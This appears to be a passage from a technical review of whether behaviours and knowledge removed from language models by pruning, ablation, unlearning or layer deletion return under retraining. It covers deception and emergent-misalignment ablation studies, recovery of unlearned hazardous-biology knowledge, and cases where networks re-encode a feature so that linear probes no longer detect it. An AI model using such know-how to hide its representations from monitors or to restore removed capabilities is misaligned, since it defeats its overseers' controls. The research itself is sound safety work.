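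The fast recovery is well supported, and other neurons probably account for it, but that explanation is unproven. One could settle the question by repeating the experiment with an explicit mask and then restoring the pruned neurons at the end.

### The random control

In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons cut F1 by 51%, while removing the half most tied to place names cut it by only 11%. This is the opposite of what random pruning is meant to show as a control, which is that removing the chosen neurons does more damage.

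Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons are unlikely to capture concepts that matter for the task. But if the salient neurons were the ones that mattered, removing them should have done more damage than removing random ones. Their result suggests that the ranking identified neurons whose activity differs on place names, and that DistilGPT2 can work without most of them.

Depth probably explains part of the difference. Very few of DistilGPT2's salient neurons are in its lowest layer, so targeted pruning left that layer almost whole, whereas random pruning removed about half of it, and damage to the lowest layer affects every layer above. In DistilBERT, targeted pruning removed a large part of the lowest layer, around 43% by the paper's layer counts, and the score fell to 0.034. A fairer control would remove as many random neurons from each layer as targeted pruning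 did. The paper reports no random control for DistilBERT, so removing any half of that model might cause the same fall.

The evidence on recovery speed has a similar problem. DistilGPT2 took about eight epochs to pass its original score after random pruning and two after targeted pruning. The paper treats this as a sign that recovery is faster when the removed neurons carry a concept, but the randomly pruned model started from a much lower score and so had more to regain.

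Both pruned versions of DistilGPT2 ended up better than the original, which suggests that the original had not finished learning the task after three epochs. Eight more epochs would probably have improved it without any pruning. The experiment needs a control model with the same extra training, like the one Baroni and colleagues used.

### Ablating the same function again and again

If a function moves to other neurons after its original ones are removed, one could remove those too and repeat until the function is gone. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried this with deception in DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. Deception here means giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for a false statement.

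GPT-4 wrote 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements for the experiment. Kapelko ran the model on both sets and used sparse autoencoders to break up the activity of its MLPs in layers 2 and 3. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Each feature received a deception score:

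$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{highest activation on deceptive statements}}{\text{average activation on truthful statements} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the features with the highest scores, stopping before the damage to general prediction exceeded a set limit. Five epochs of fine-tuning on the deceptive statements followed, and then the next cycle began.

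Over ten cycles, the score fell after every ablation and recovered during fine-tuning, often to a higher level than before. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its other abilities.

The experiment can't support that conclusion because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of deceptive statements, which taught the behaviour directly. A model with no trace of the original function would also have learned to produce such statements. Testing whether the old function helped would require comparing how quickly the ablated model relearned the behaviour with how quickly a model that had never had the function learned it.

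The score also measures features, not the text the model writes. Because it divides a maximum by an average, a feature unrelated to deception can score high. For example, a feature that averages 1 and peaks at 5 on both kinds of statement scores about 5. The score drops after each ablation partly because Kapelko set the activations of removed features to zero when computing it.

Kapelko did not run a control that removed random features, and acknowledges that one would have strengthened the evidence. Interpreting the rise in perplexity also requires a control model that goes through the same fine-tuning with nothing removed, because most of the rise happened during fine-tuning. Ten cycles of five epochs add up to 50 passes through the same 1,000 short statements, and training that narrow would likely harm a small model's general predictions even without ablation.

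Kapelko at first blocked the same features in every cycle. After one round of fine-tuning, perplexity had reached 120, and the same positions in the feature list no longer seemed to represent the same things. A feature found before retraining may therefore be the wrong one for tracking the function afterwards, even if the function has not moved far.

### Why training rebuilds what an ablation removes

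In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what happens when training continues while a direction in the residual stream, rather than a neuron, is ablated. Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that points along it. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, this multiplies the activation by $P = I - dd^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

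In their simplest model, the input $x$ contains some core features and one unwanted feature $x_u$. An encoder $W$ turns the input into an activation, $P$ removes the direction that carries the unwanted feature, and a final layer with weights $w$ reads the result:

$$\hat y = w^\top P W x.$$

Let $W_u$ be the column of encoder weights that reads the unwanted feature, and $\delta$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Under gradient descent, the column changes at the rate

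$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}(\delta\, x_u).$$

The average on the right measures how strongly the remaining errors correlate with the unwanted feature. If the feature would help predict the training data, the average is not zero, and the encoder immediately starts writing the feature in another direction. The factor $Pw$ gives this new direction, which is the one the final layer already reads, minus the part that the ablation removes. In a simulation, the correlation between the final layer's input and the unwanted feature rose from 0.02 just after the ablation to 0.61 during retraining.

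The growth of $v$ in the toy network is the simplest case of this rule. The equations also explain the overshoot when the component comes back. Nothing along $d$ receives a training signal, so the old weights there stay as they were. Without the ablation, the output is

$$w^\top W x = w^\top P W x + (w^\top d)(d^\top W x).$$

The first term includes the newly learned route and the second is the old one, so lifting the ablation adds the two together.

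Fel and colleagues extended the argument to networks with a residual stream. Every layer before the point of ablation receives the same training signal to rebuild the feature, because the stream carries that signal back unchanged. Later layers can't recover the feature by themselves, since the feature doesn't reach them. The replacement should therefore appear at or before the point of ablation.

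The average $\mathbb{E}(\delta\, x_u)$ also depends on whether the training data require the removed function. Lo and colleagues, like Kapelko, trained their models on data that did, so the rule predicts that the function will come back. If the data do not require it, training may do little or nothing to rebuild it.

### Ablating a direction throughout fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to stop a model from learning something it would otherwise pick up from the training data. They find directions for an unwanted concept, ablate them at every step of fine-tuning, and then lift the ablation and test the model.

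Most experiments of this kind use emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fitting the training data only requires writing insecure code, so the model could in principle learn to do that without the broader change.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that concept ablation fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The models were tested with the ablation lifted, which is close to testing a model after restoring a removed component. The unwanted behaviour did not reach full strength through another route, and it did not return when the ablated directions became available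 again. The remaining misalignment could still have come through another route.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a more extreme result with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions that existed before any harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 0.0% when these directions were ablated throughout fine-tuning, and 27.5% when the same number of random directions were ablated instead.

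The ablated model also did not give the bad advice it had trained on, and its score on that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. It may have failed to learn from the data, in which case the result is little evidence about whether it could have learned the narrow behaviour by another route. Nadaf points out that the narrow score uses the same scale as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers better will lower it. A zero is stronger evidence that the model did not learn the behaviour if the directions are back in place during the test, because otherwise the ablation may only be hiding what the model learned.

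Ablating after training reduced misalignment much less. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice, misalignment fell by only 36%. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated a model's own misalignment direction after training, misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. The remaining misalignment could come from other routes that formed during fine-tuning or from later layers that compensate for the ablation, and neither experiment separates the two.

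*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports the same contrast for insecure code. Holding four features at zero while the model wrote left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, but fine-tuning with them held at zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar attributes the first result to redundant circuits that compensate during the forward pass, but did not measure any compensation. The paper gives few details of the fine-tuning and reports no comparison with random features, so it adds little evidence.

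The method of blocking also matters, because blocking one way of writing a signal does little if the model can still use the signal. Nadaf also tried leaving the activations alone and instead stopping the weight updates from pointing along the directions. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

### Steering can make the behaviour stronger

During full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt steered a Qwen2.5 model away from its misalignment direction. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount along a direction in the model's activations. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions left it at or below its normal level. The result held across three training runs.

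The toy network shows how this could happen. Suppose the researcher leaves A intact but subtracts 0.5 from the output during training, with the target still at 0.8. The network learns to produce 1.3, so that 0.8 remains after the subtraction. When the subtraction stops, the output rises to 1.3. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt offer a similar explanation, that training compensates for the subtraction.

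Full ablation does not create this incentive, because it removes everything the model writes along the direction, however much that is. The model can only use a different direction, and it will do so if that helps it fit the training data. By the same reasoning, steering towards an unwanted trait during training should reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues that uses steering in this way.

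Drake and Eberstadt think the kind of training data also matters. In their account, training on insecure code uses the misalignment direction as a shortcut, so removing that direction works. Training on openly harmful medical advice spreads the behaviour over many parts of the model, so suppressing one direction is less likely to help. Nadaf's result with openly bad advice doesn't clearly fit this account, but Nadaf ablated several directions instead of steering along one, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

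### What longer training does

A behaviour that is blocked during a short fine-tuning run may still emerge by another route if training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model for using a chosen set of misalignment features in layer 20. The method suppressed emergent misalignment well when fine-tuning lasted one epoch, but the misalignment returned with longer training, even though the penalty was still in force.

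To test whether layers after the twentieth had learned to work around the penalty, the researchers repeated the training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. The misalignment still returned, so the new route must have formed in the first 20 layers and produced a signal that the frozen layers could already use. Both findings agree with the mathematics of Fel and colleagues, in which earlier layers rebuild the feature along directions that later layers already use. But a penalty on chosen features is weaker than an ablation, because the model can still use those features a little and the list of features may be incomplete from the start.

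This is the best evidence so far that an unwanted behaviour can move under sustained training pressure even when the data don't directly require it. It also limits what the successes show, because a result after one epoch can't establish whether the model is unable to form another route for the behaviour or only forms it slowly.

### Moving the ablation along with the function

If the model writes a feature in a new direction, one could find that direction and ablate it too. Fel and colleagues simulated this in a small residual network by searching again for the unwanted feature every $K$ steps and updating the ablation. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it.

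| | Updates every 20 steps or more | Updates every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's variation that a linear probe can read | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new ablation | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

A probe is a small model used to detect a feature in the activations, and a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of them. With slow updates, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that the linear probe could detect. The network rebuilt it along the direction used for the core features, so each new ablation removed some of the core features too, and the accuracy fell below 0.652.

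With fast updates, the linear probe found almost nothing, yet the network performed about as well as it would with full use of the feature. A nonlinear probe could still recover 99% of the feature's variation. The network had stored the feature multiplied by a core feature. Suppose the unwanted feature is either 1 or −1 and the core feature is positive as often as negative. Their product is then positive half the time for both values of the unwanted feature, so its average doesn't reveal which value the feature has, and a linear ablation has nothing to remove. A later layer that also receives the core feature can recover the unwanted one.

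The network needs a nonlinear layer after the ablation to decode the hidden form. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, the hidden form was still present but accuracy fell to 0.50. The simulation used a single training run of a tiny network, so the specific update intervals won't apply to language models.

Their experiments on language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly show the simpler kind of move. In one, they fine-tuned a Mistral and a Llama model with a penalty computed using a probe for harmful content. Within 50 updates the original probe's ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly trained linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. The models could still distinguish harmful from harmless answers but encoded the difference differently. The models also gave far fewer harmful answers than before, so the representation had moved but the behaviour had not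 returned.

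## Whether a returning behaviour survived, moved or was learned again

A removed behaviour that comes back during training has three possible explanations. It may have survived in the weights, so that training only had to make it usable again. It may have moved to other components, which built on what was left in the model. Or the model may have learned it again from the new data, as a model that never had it would.

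The explanations overlap because they concern two different questions, where the information came from and which components use it now. A fact the model relearns from new data can end up in different neurons, and a researcher who only compared the neurons before and after would conclude that the fact had moved. The explanations still make different predictions for cases where only one of them applies.

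| | Survived | Moved | Learned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of return | Much faster than in a model that never had the behaviour | Somewhat faster than in such a model | About the same as in such a model |
| Data needed | Little, and it need not contain the lost information | Data that reward the behaviour, but perhaps not every lost fact | Data that contain the lost information |
| Components that carry it afterwards | Mostly the original ones | Different ones | Any that training can change |

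Without a comparison, the speed of recovery is weak evidence of whether a behaviour survived or was learned again. An easy behaviour returns quickly even if the model has to learn it from nothing, and a badly damaged model may be slow to recover a behaviour that partly survived.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test is to train on the removed material and count the steps until the ability returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this count has no baseline. If an ability returns after 100 steps, the count doesn't show whether the information was hidden or gone. The training data may also have taught the model the answers.

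They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the correct answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training texts had given that year, the weights after perfect unlearning would not be predictably different.

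Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They made the model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. If retraining on the year Pac-Man came out brings back the year Juan Carlos became king, the second date must still have been in the weights.

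Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted facts, another disrupts its activations on the unwanted topic, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The main comparison included only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

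The rate was at least 88% with every method for facts that the model had learned in pretraining, which covered historical dates, general academic subjects, and security and biology questions. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger disrupted the activations so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the held-out dates.

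A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because the questions have four options and guessing gives 25%. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one recovers to 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has only about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. That is still far more than a model without the facts should achieve.

### What happens when the model never knew the facts

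The held-out design works only if the retraining facts reveal nothing about the test facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and gave each a random birth year. They took a model that had never been trained on these birth years, trained it on four of the five groups and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, which is close to guessing, especially since it was the highest of several attempts.

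They also fine-tuned a model to learn the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. When the unlearning method worked by disrupting activations, retraining recovered much of the accuracy. With the other two methods, the recovery rate was under 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that never knew them would have about the same rate.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to undo. Experiments that teach a model something and then remove it may therefore make removal look easier than it is for pretrained knowledge. Their evidence comes from one dataset, and the result was sensitive to its details. In an earlier version of the dataset, some names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned facts. Without the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered the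 facts for two of the unlearning methods.

A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence than a high one. If the model hides each fact in a different part of the network, making some facts usable again may do nothing for the others. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts had survived:

- They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly.
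- They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. At the same time, they trained the model to keep other birthdays, which forced it to hide particular people's dates instead of birthdays in general.
- Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised the held-out unlearned birthdays to 83%.

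The test therefore found facts that the model was hiding person by person. It could still miss facts hidden in a more scattered way.

This design suits separate facts but not general skills. Training on some programming problems helps a model solve others, so higher scores on held-out problems could be new learning. For skills, researchers need to compare how fast the altered model regains the ability with how fast a model that never had it learns it.

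### Models whose training data left the subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models for a body of specialised knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a short final stage. They then tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous facts.

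For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model to scramble its own activations on an unwanted topic, a method called circuit breaking. Before any further training, the filtered and circuit-broken models performed about equally badly on the questions. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of training on specialised biology texts, or about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of the circuit-broken models. This estimate compares how much training each could withstand and is not an exact ratio of the times they took to reach the same score.

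In an even more informative experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve. Since the articles didn't teach the filtered models the missing facts, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model must have survived in its weights.

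The filtered models' slow relearning can't be attributed entirely to the missing target facts. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed harmless documents that would have made those facts easier to learn. General test scores did not fall, but these tests could miss gaps in specialised background knowledge. A model that had lost only the target facts would keep that background and might relearn the facts faster, even if no trace of them remained. The filtered models could still use such facts, since they answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

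Multiple-choice scores can also rise even when no knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of biology questions. When they trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology texts, the score often went up. They suspect the models became better at exploiting patterns in the questions. To reduce the problem, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test they scored each answer separately.

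The security and biology questions that Deeb and Roger used come from the same benchmark, so shortcuts may have contributed to the recovery on those questions. Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the recovery was just as clear on questions about historical dates, where all four options are years with the same number of digits.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for general tendencies than for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This may be because a model needs no particular facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, so it can learn the tendency quickly from a few examples. If so, the rapid return of a tendency is poor evidence that it survived.

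### Fresh networks that imitate an unlearned model

Instead of filtering what a model sees in training, researchers can keep its behaviour the same and change its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities.

One study trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, intending to remove its Korean later. It also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on English alone. It then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, so behavioural tests could hardly have distinguished the three models.

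The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and comparing the models using the rate that restored Korean fastest in each. The student that had once been bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the student with random starting weights relearned it about as fast as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model when the researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

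Since all three models behaved alike at the start, the head start must have come from the weights of the formerly bilingual student. This comparison provides the baseline for relearning speed that Deeb and Roger found missing. It does not show whether most of the original mechanism survived or only parts useful for learning Korean.

In practice no oracle is available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. A fresh student relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned model it imitated, and in some cases it progressed at close to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. The paper shows these differences as learning curves and doesn't give a single number for the slowdown.

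How well a fresh student resists relearning also depends on the quality of the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiment, the activation-disrupting method left a model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. A method that makes the model's predictions on the unwanted material as uncertain as possible left 1.3% and 80%, respectively. The student that imitated the first model resisted relearning less than the student that imitated the second, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the poorer starting point.

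They also varied how much of the old weights the student inherited. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the unlearned model and $N$ a set of random weights. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student keeps every weight, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the wanted abilities.

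The more the researchers damaged the old weights, the more slowly the removed ability came back. Korean returned noticeably more slowly with $\alpha$ at 0.2, while arithmetic did so only at about 0.55. An ability can therefore survive in part, with enough left for the model to relearn it faster but not enough to use it.

General damage can produce a similar slowdown. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, and their repair stage used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. At $\alpha = 0.25$, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%, and at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the level of guessing. A model this badly damaged would probably be slow to learn anything. For the same reason, a slow return after half a network's neurons are pruned does not show that those neurons held all the relevant information.

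### Components change roles in ordinary training

Relearning speed can show that something survived, but not which components carry it. Comparing the important components before and after retraining may not settle this, because components also change roles when none have been removed.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this process in the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 versions of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each saved version for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task.

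In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same throughout.

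The method for solving the indirect-object task also stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit at the end of training and found much the same steps as in GPT-2 Small. For each step, they then measured how much of the relevant effect came from the expected type of head. The name movers and copy-suppressing heads scored above 70% in every version the researchers tested after the circuit formed. The other steps generally scored above 50%, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles.

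Larger models tended to have more stable circuits, although some circuits changed considerably even late in training. Part of this change may come from the circuit search, which kept the smallest circuit it could find that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. A head near the cutoff could therefore enter or leave the circuit even if its behaviour barely changed. That doesn't explain the change in successor heads in Pythia-160M, where one head's measured behaviour faded as another's grew.

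Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair helps keep performance stable during these changes, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible because if other heads compensate when one weakens, the prediction error barely rises and training does little to restore the original head.

Showing that a removal caused a function to move requires a control model with nothing removed. If the control's important components change just as much, the removal did not cause the change. The Pythia results don't show how much change is normal in a short retraining run, since the changes they record happened over billions of tokens. They also cover only simple tasks in one family of models.

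### What the neuron-removal experiments can exclude

In the pruning experiment by Lo and colleagues, DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability just after pruning, so the recovery required changes to the weights. This rules out only the simplest form of survival, in which the remaining network could still do the task without further training.

Useful parts of the old ability could have survived, and a small change to the remaining neurons' weights may have been enough to make those parts work together again. A low score before retraining does not rule this out, as the example of the formerly bilingual student shows. Retraining may even have restored the original neurons.

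The experiment also does not rule out that the model learned the task again from the labelled place names in the retraining data. Testing it on unfamiliar names would not settle this, because recognising places is a general skill. DistilBERT regained most of its score in two epochs, which is not much faster than the three it originally took to learn the whole task. To show that the earlier training helped, the researchers would need to prune the same neurons from a model that had never learned the task, then train it on the same data. If that model reached the same score just as quickly, general knowledge of language would be enough to explain the recovery.

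If the pruned neurons did stay off, other neurons must have carried out the task afterwards. That would show where the function ended up, but not whether the information came from the old weights or the new labels. The shift in the ranking of neurons was weak evidence of a move, and the experiment had no control for ordinary turnover in that ranking.

The results of Kapelko's repeated ablations are consistent with the same explanations. Deception in that experiment was also a tendency rather than a set of precise facts, so even a very fast return would be weak evidence that it had survived.

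## Removing whole layers permanently

Engineers delete whole layers from language models to make them smaller and faster. The next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training. Until training resumes, deleting a layer has the same effect as zero ablation, but a deleted layer has no weights to retrain.

Deletion also reduces the number of steps a model can perform in sequence, because each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. The indirect-object circuit, for example, needs at least three attention layers in the right order, because the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which depend on the heads that detect the repeated name. A model with fewer layers than steps would have to solve the task in a different way. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP uses the output of that layer's attention, so deleting a layer removes two steps. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in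 parallel, so deleting a layer removes only one step.

### Why one deletion may do little harm

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Let $z^l$ be the stream after layer $l$, and let $f_l$ be what the layer's attention and MLP add to it together. For a model with $L$ layers,

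$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l(z^{l-1}).$$

If the sum had many independent terms, dropping one would barely change the total. The terms are not independent, however, because each layer reads the running sum. When layer $k$ is missing, layer $k+1$ reads $z^{k-1}$ instead of $z^k$, and the stream after it changes by

$$-f_k(z^{k-1}) + \big[f_{k+1}(z^{k-1}) - f_{k+1}(z^k)\big].$$

The first term is the lost contribution. The bracket is the next layer's response to its new input, which can offset some of the loss or add to it. If layer $k$ normally changes the stream very little, both terms should be small. The same reasoning applies to a block of several layers whose output is close to its input. Deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one, because the error passes through more layers.

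### Deleting and swapping layers without retraining

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and ran them on ordinary text. Without retraining, the models' top predictions matched those of the intact models 72% to 95% of the time.

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model Lad and colleagues tested, leaving predictions very uncertain and spread over many tokens. They think this layer extends the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and that the rest of the network can't process the current token properly without it. The last layers were also sensitive to deletion, while the middle layers were the most robust.

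In a second experiment, they kept every layer but swapped two adjacent ones. In the middle of the model, this did less harm than deleting a layer. Some adjacent layers therefore don't depend strictly on each other's output, which suggests that models use only part of their depth for steps that must happen in sequence. The swap moved each layer by only one place, so it doesn't show how many layers a model could do without.

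Lad and colleagues suggest that several pathways contribute to the same prediction, possibly with some self-repair. When deleting a layer does no harm, the layer may have contributed little, or later layers may have made up for its loss. Lad and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish these explanations, which would require measuring the layer's direct effect, as in the experiments on the Hydra effect.

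Measuring agreement on single tokens can also understate the damage to a long answer. If a shortened model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, its chance of agreeing on 100 tokens in a row is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many differences would be harmless changes of wording, but one wrong digit in a calculation can make every later step wrong.

### Choosing a block of layers and healing the model

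Gromov and colleagues removed many layers at once from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the stream entering the block with the stream leaving it, at the last token of each text:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{z^{l}\cdot z^{l+n}}{\lVert z^{l}\rVert\,\lVert z^{l+n}\rVert}\right).$$

This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. If the stream has length 100 and the block adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the stream turns by about 2.9 degrees and the distance is 0.016. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over many texts and deleted the block with the smallest average. In most models, this block was in the deeper layers but did not include the last one.

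A layer can have a low average distance even if it matters a lot on a few texts. If a layer turns the stream by 0.30 on one text in a thousand and by 0.01 on the others, its average distance is 0.0103, almost the same as that of a layer that turns the stream by 0.01 on every text.

After the layers were deleted, the shortened model was trained briefly on web text, a step called healing. The remaining weights were stored at 4-bit precision and kept fixed, and only small matrices added to them were trained, a method known as QLoRA. Each run used 164 or 328 million tokens and fit on one GPU.

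They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 45% to 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen, 7B and 14B | 20% |

Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its 80 layers before its question-answering accuracy collapsed. Further training after the removal ("healing") improved these scores only slightly, so most of the knowledge was usable without retraining. There is little sign that it had to move to other layers.

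Healing mattered much more when Gromov and colleagues used a simpler rule and deleted the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy then fell quickly without healing, but with healing it was about as good as under the first method. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut rather than teaching the model new knowledge. A few hundred million tokens of web text are indeed unlikely to teach a model a range of academic subjects. But the experiment had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so we can't tell how much the text contributed.

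### Accuracy and prediction loss

Before healing, the loss on web text reached the level of random guessing at about the same point as accuracy did. After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model can thus predict web text fairly well while answering exam questions no better than chance.

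Gromov and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that the loss averages over every token, and few tokens depend on any particular ability. If one token in 10,000 requires an ability and losing it adds 2 to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.0002. This increase would go unnoticed next to the general damage from deleting layers. It also provides little training signal for restoring the ability unless the data contain many examples of it.

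Performance on other tasks, including GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common sense), fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers from Llama-2-70B. MMLU accuracy remained robust to layer removal even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so long answers alone do not explain the drops. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers hold much of the knowledge and that the deeper ones matter more for calculation and reasoning.

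### Whether reasoning comes back

Later studies gave pruned models training better suited to reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each pruned model on the intact model's answers to a set of prompts. A Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out a solution.

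They then made recovery easier by training every weight on solutions to the GSM8K practice problems. Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The intact models received no extra training, but they had produced the solutions themselves, so training on those solutions would probably not have changed them much. The gap can't be due to a lack of relevant examples or to QLoRA, though longer training might still narrow it.

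To find out what was missing, Shrestha and colleagues gave the model simple arithmetic questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the right digit was its top prediction for the next token. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced accuracy, even though the test required no written reasoning. In Qwen, removing layer 23 led to many more mismatched brackets in computer code. Fine-tuning after a quarter of the layers had been removed restored some of the arithmetic ability, but accuracy stayed well below that of the intact models.

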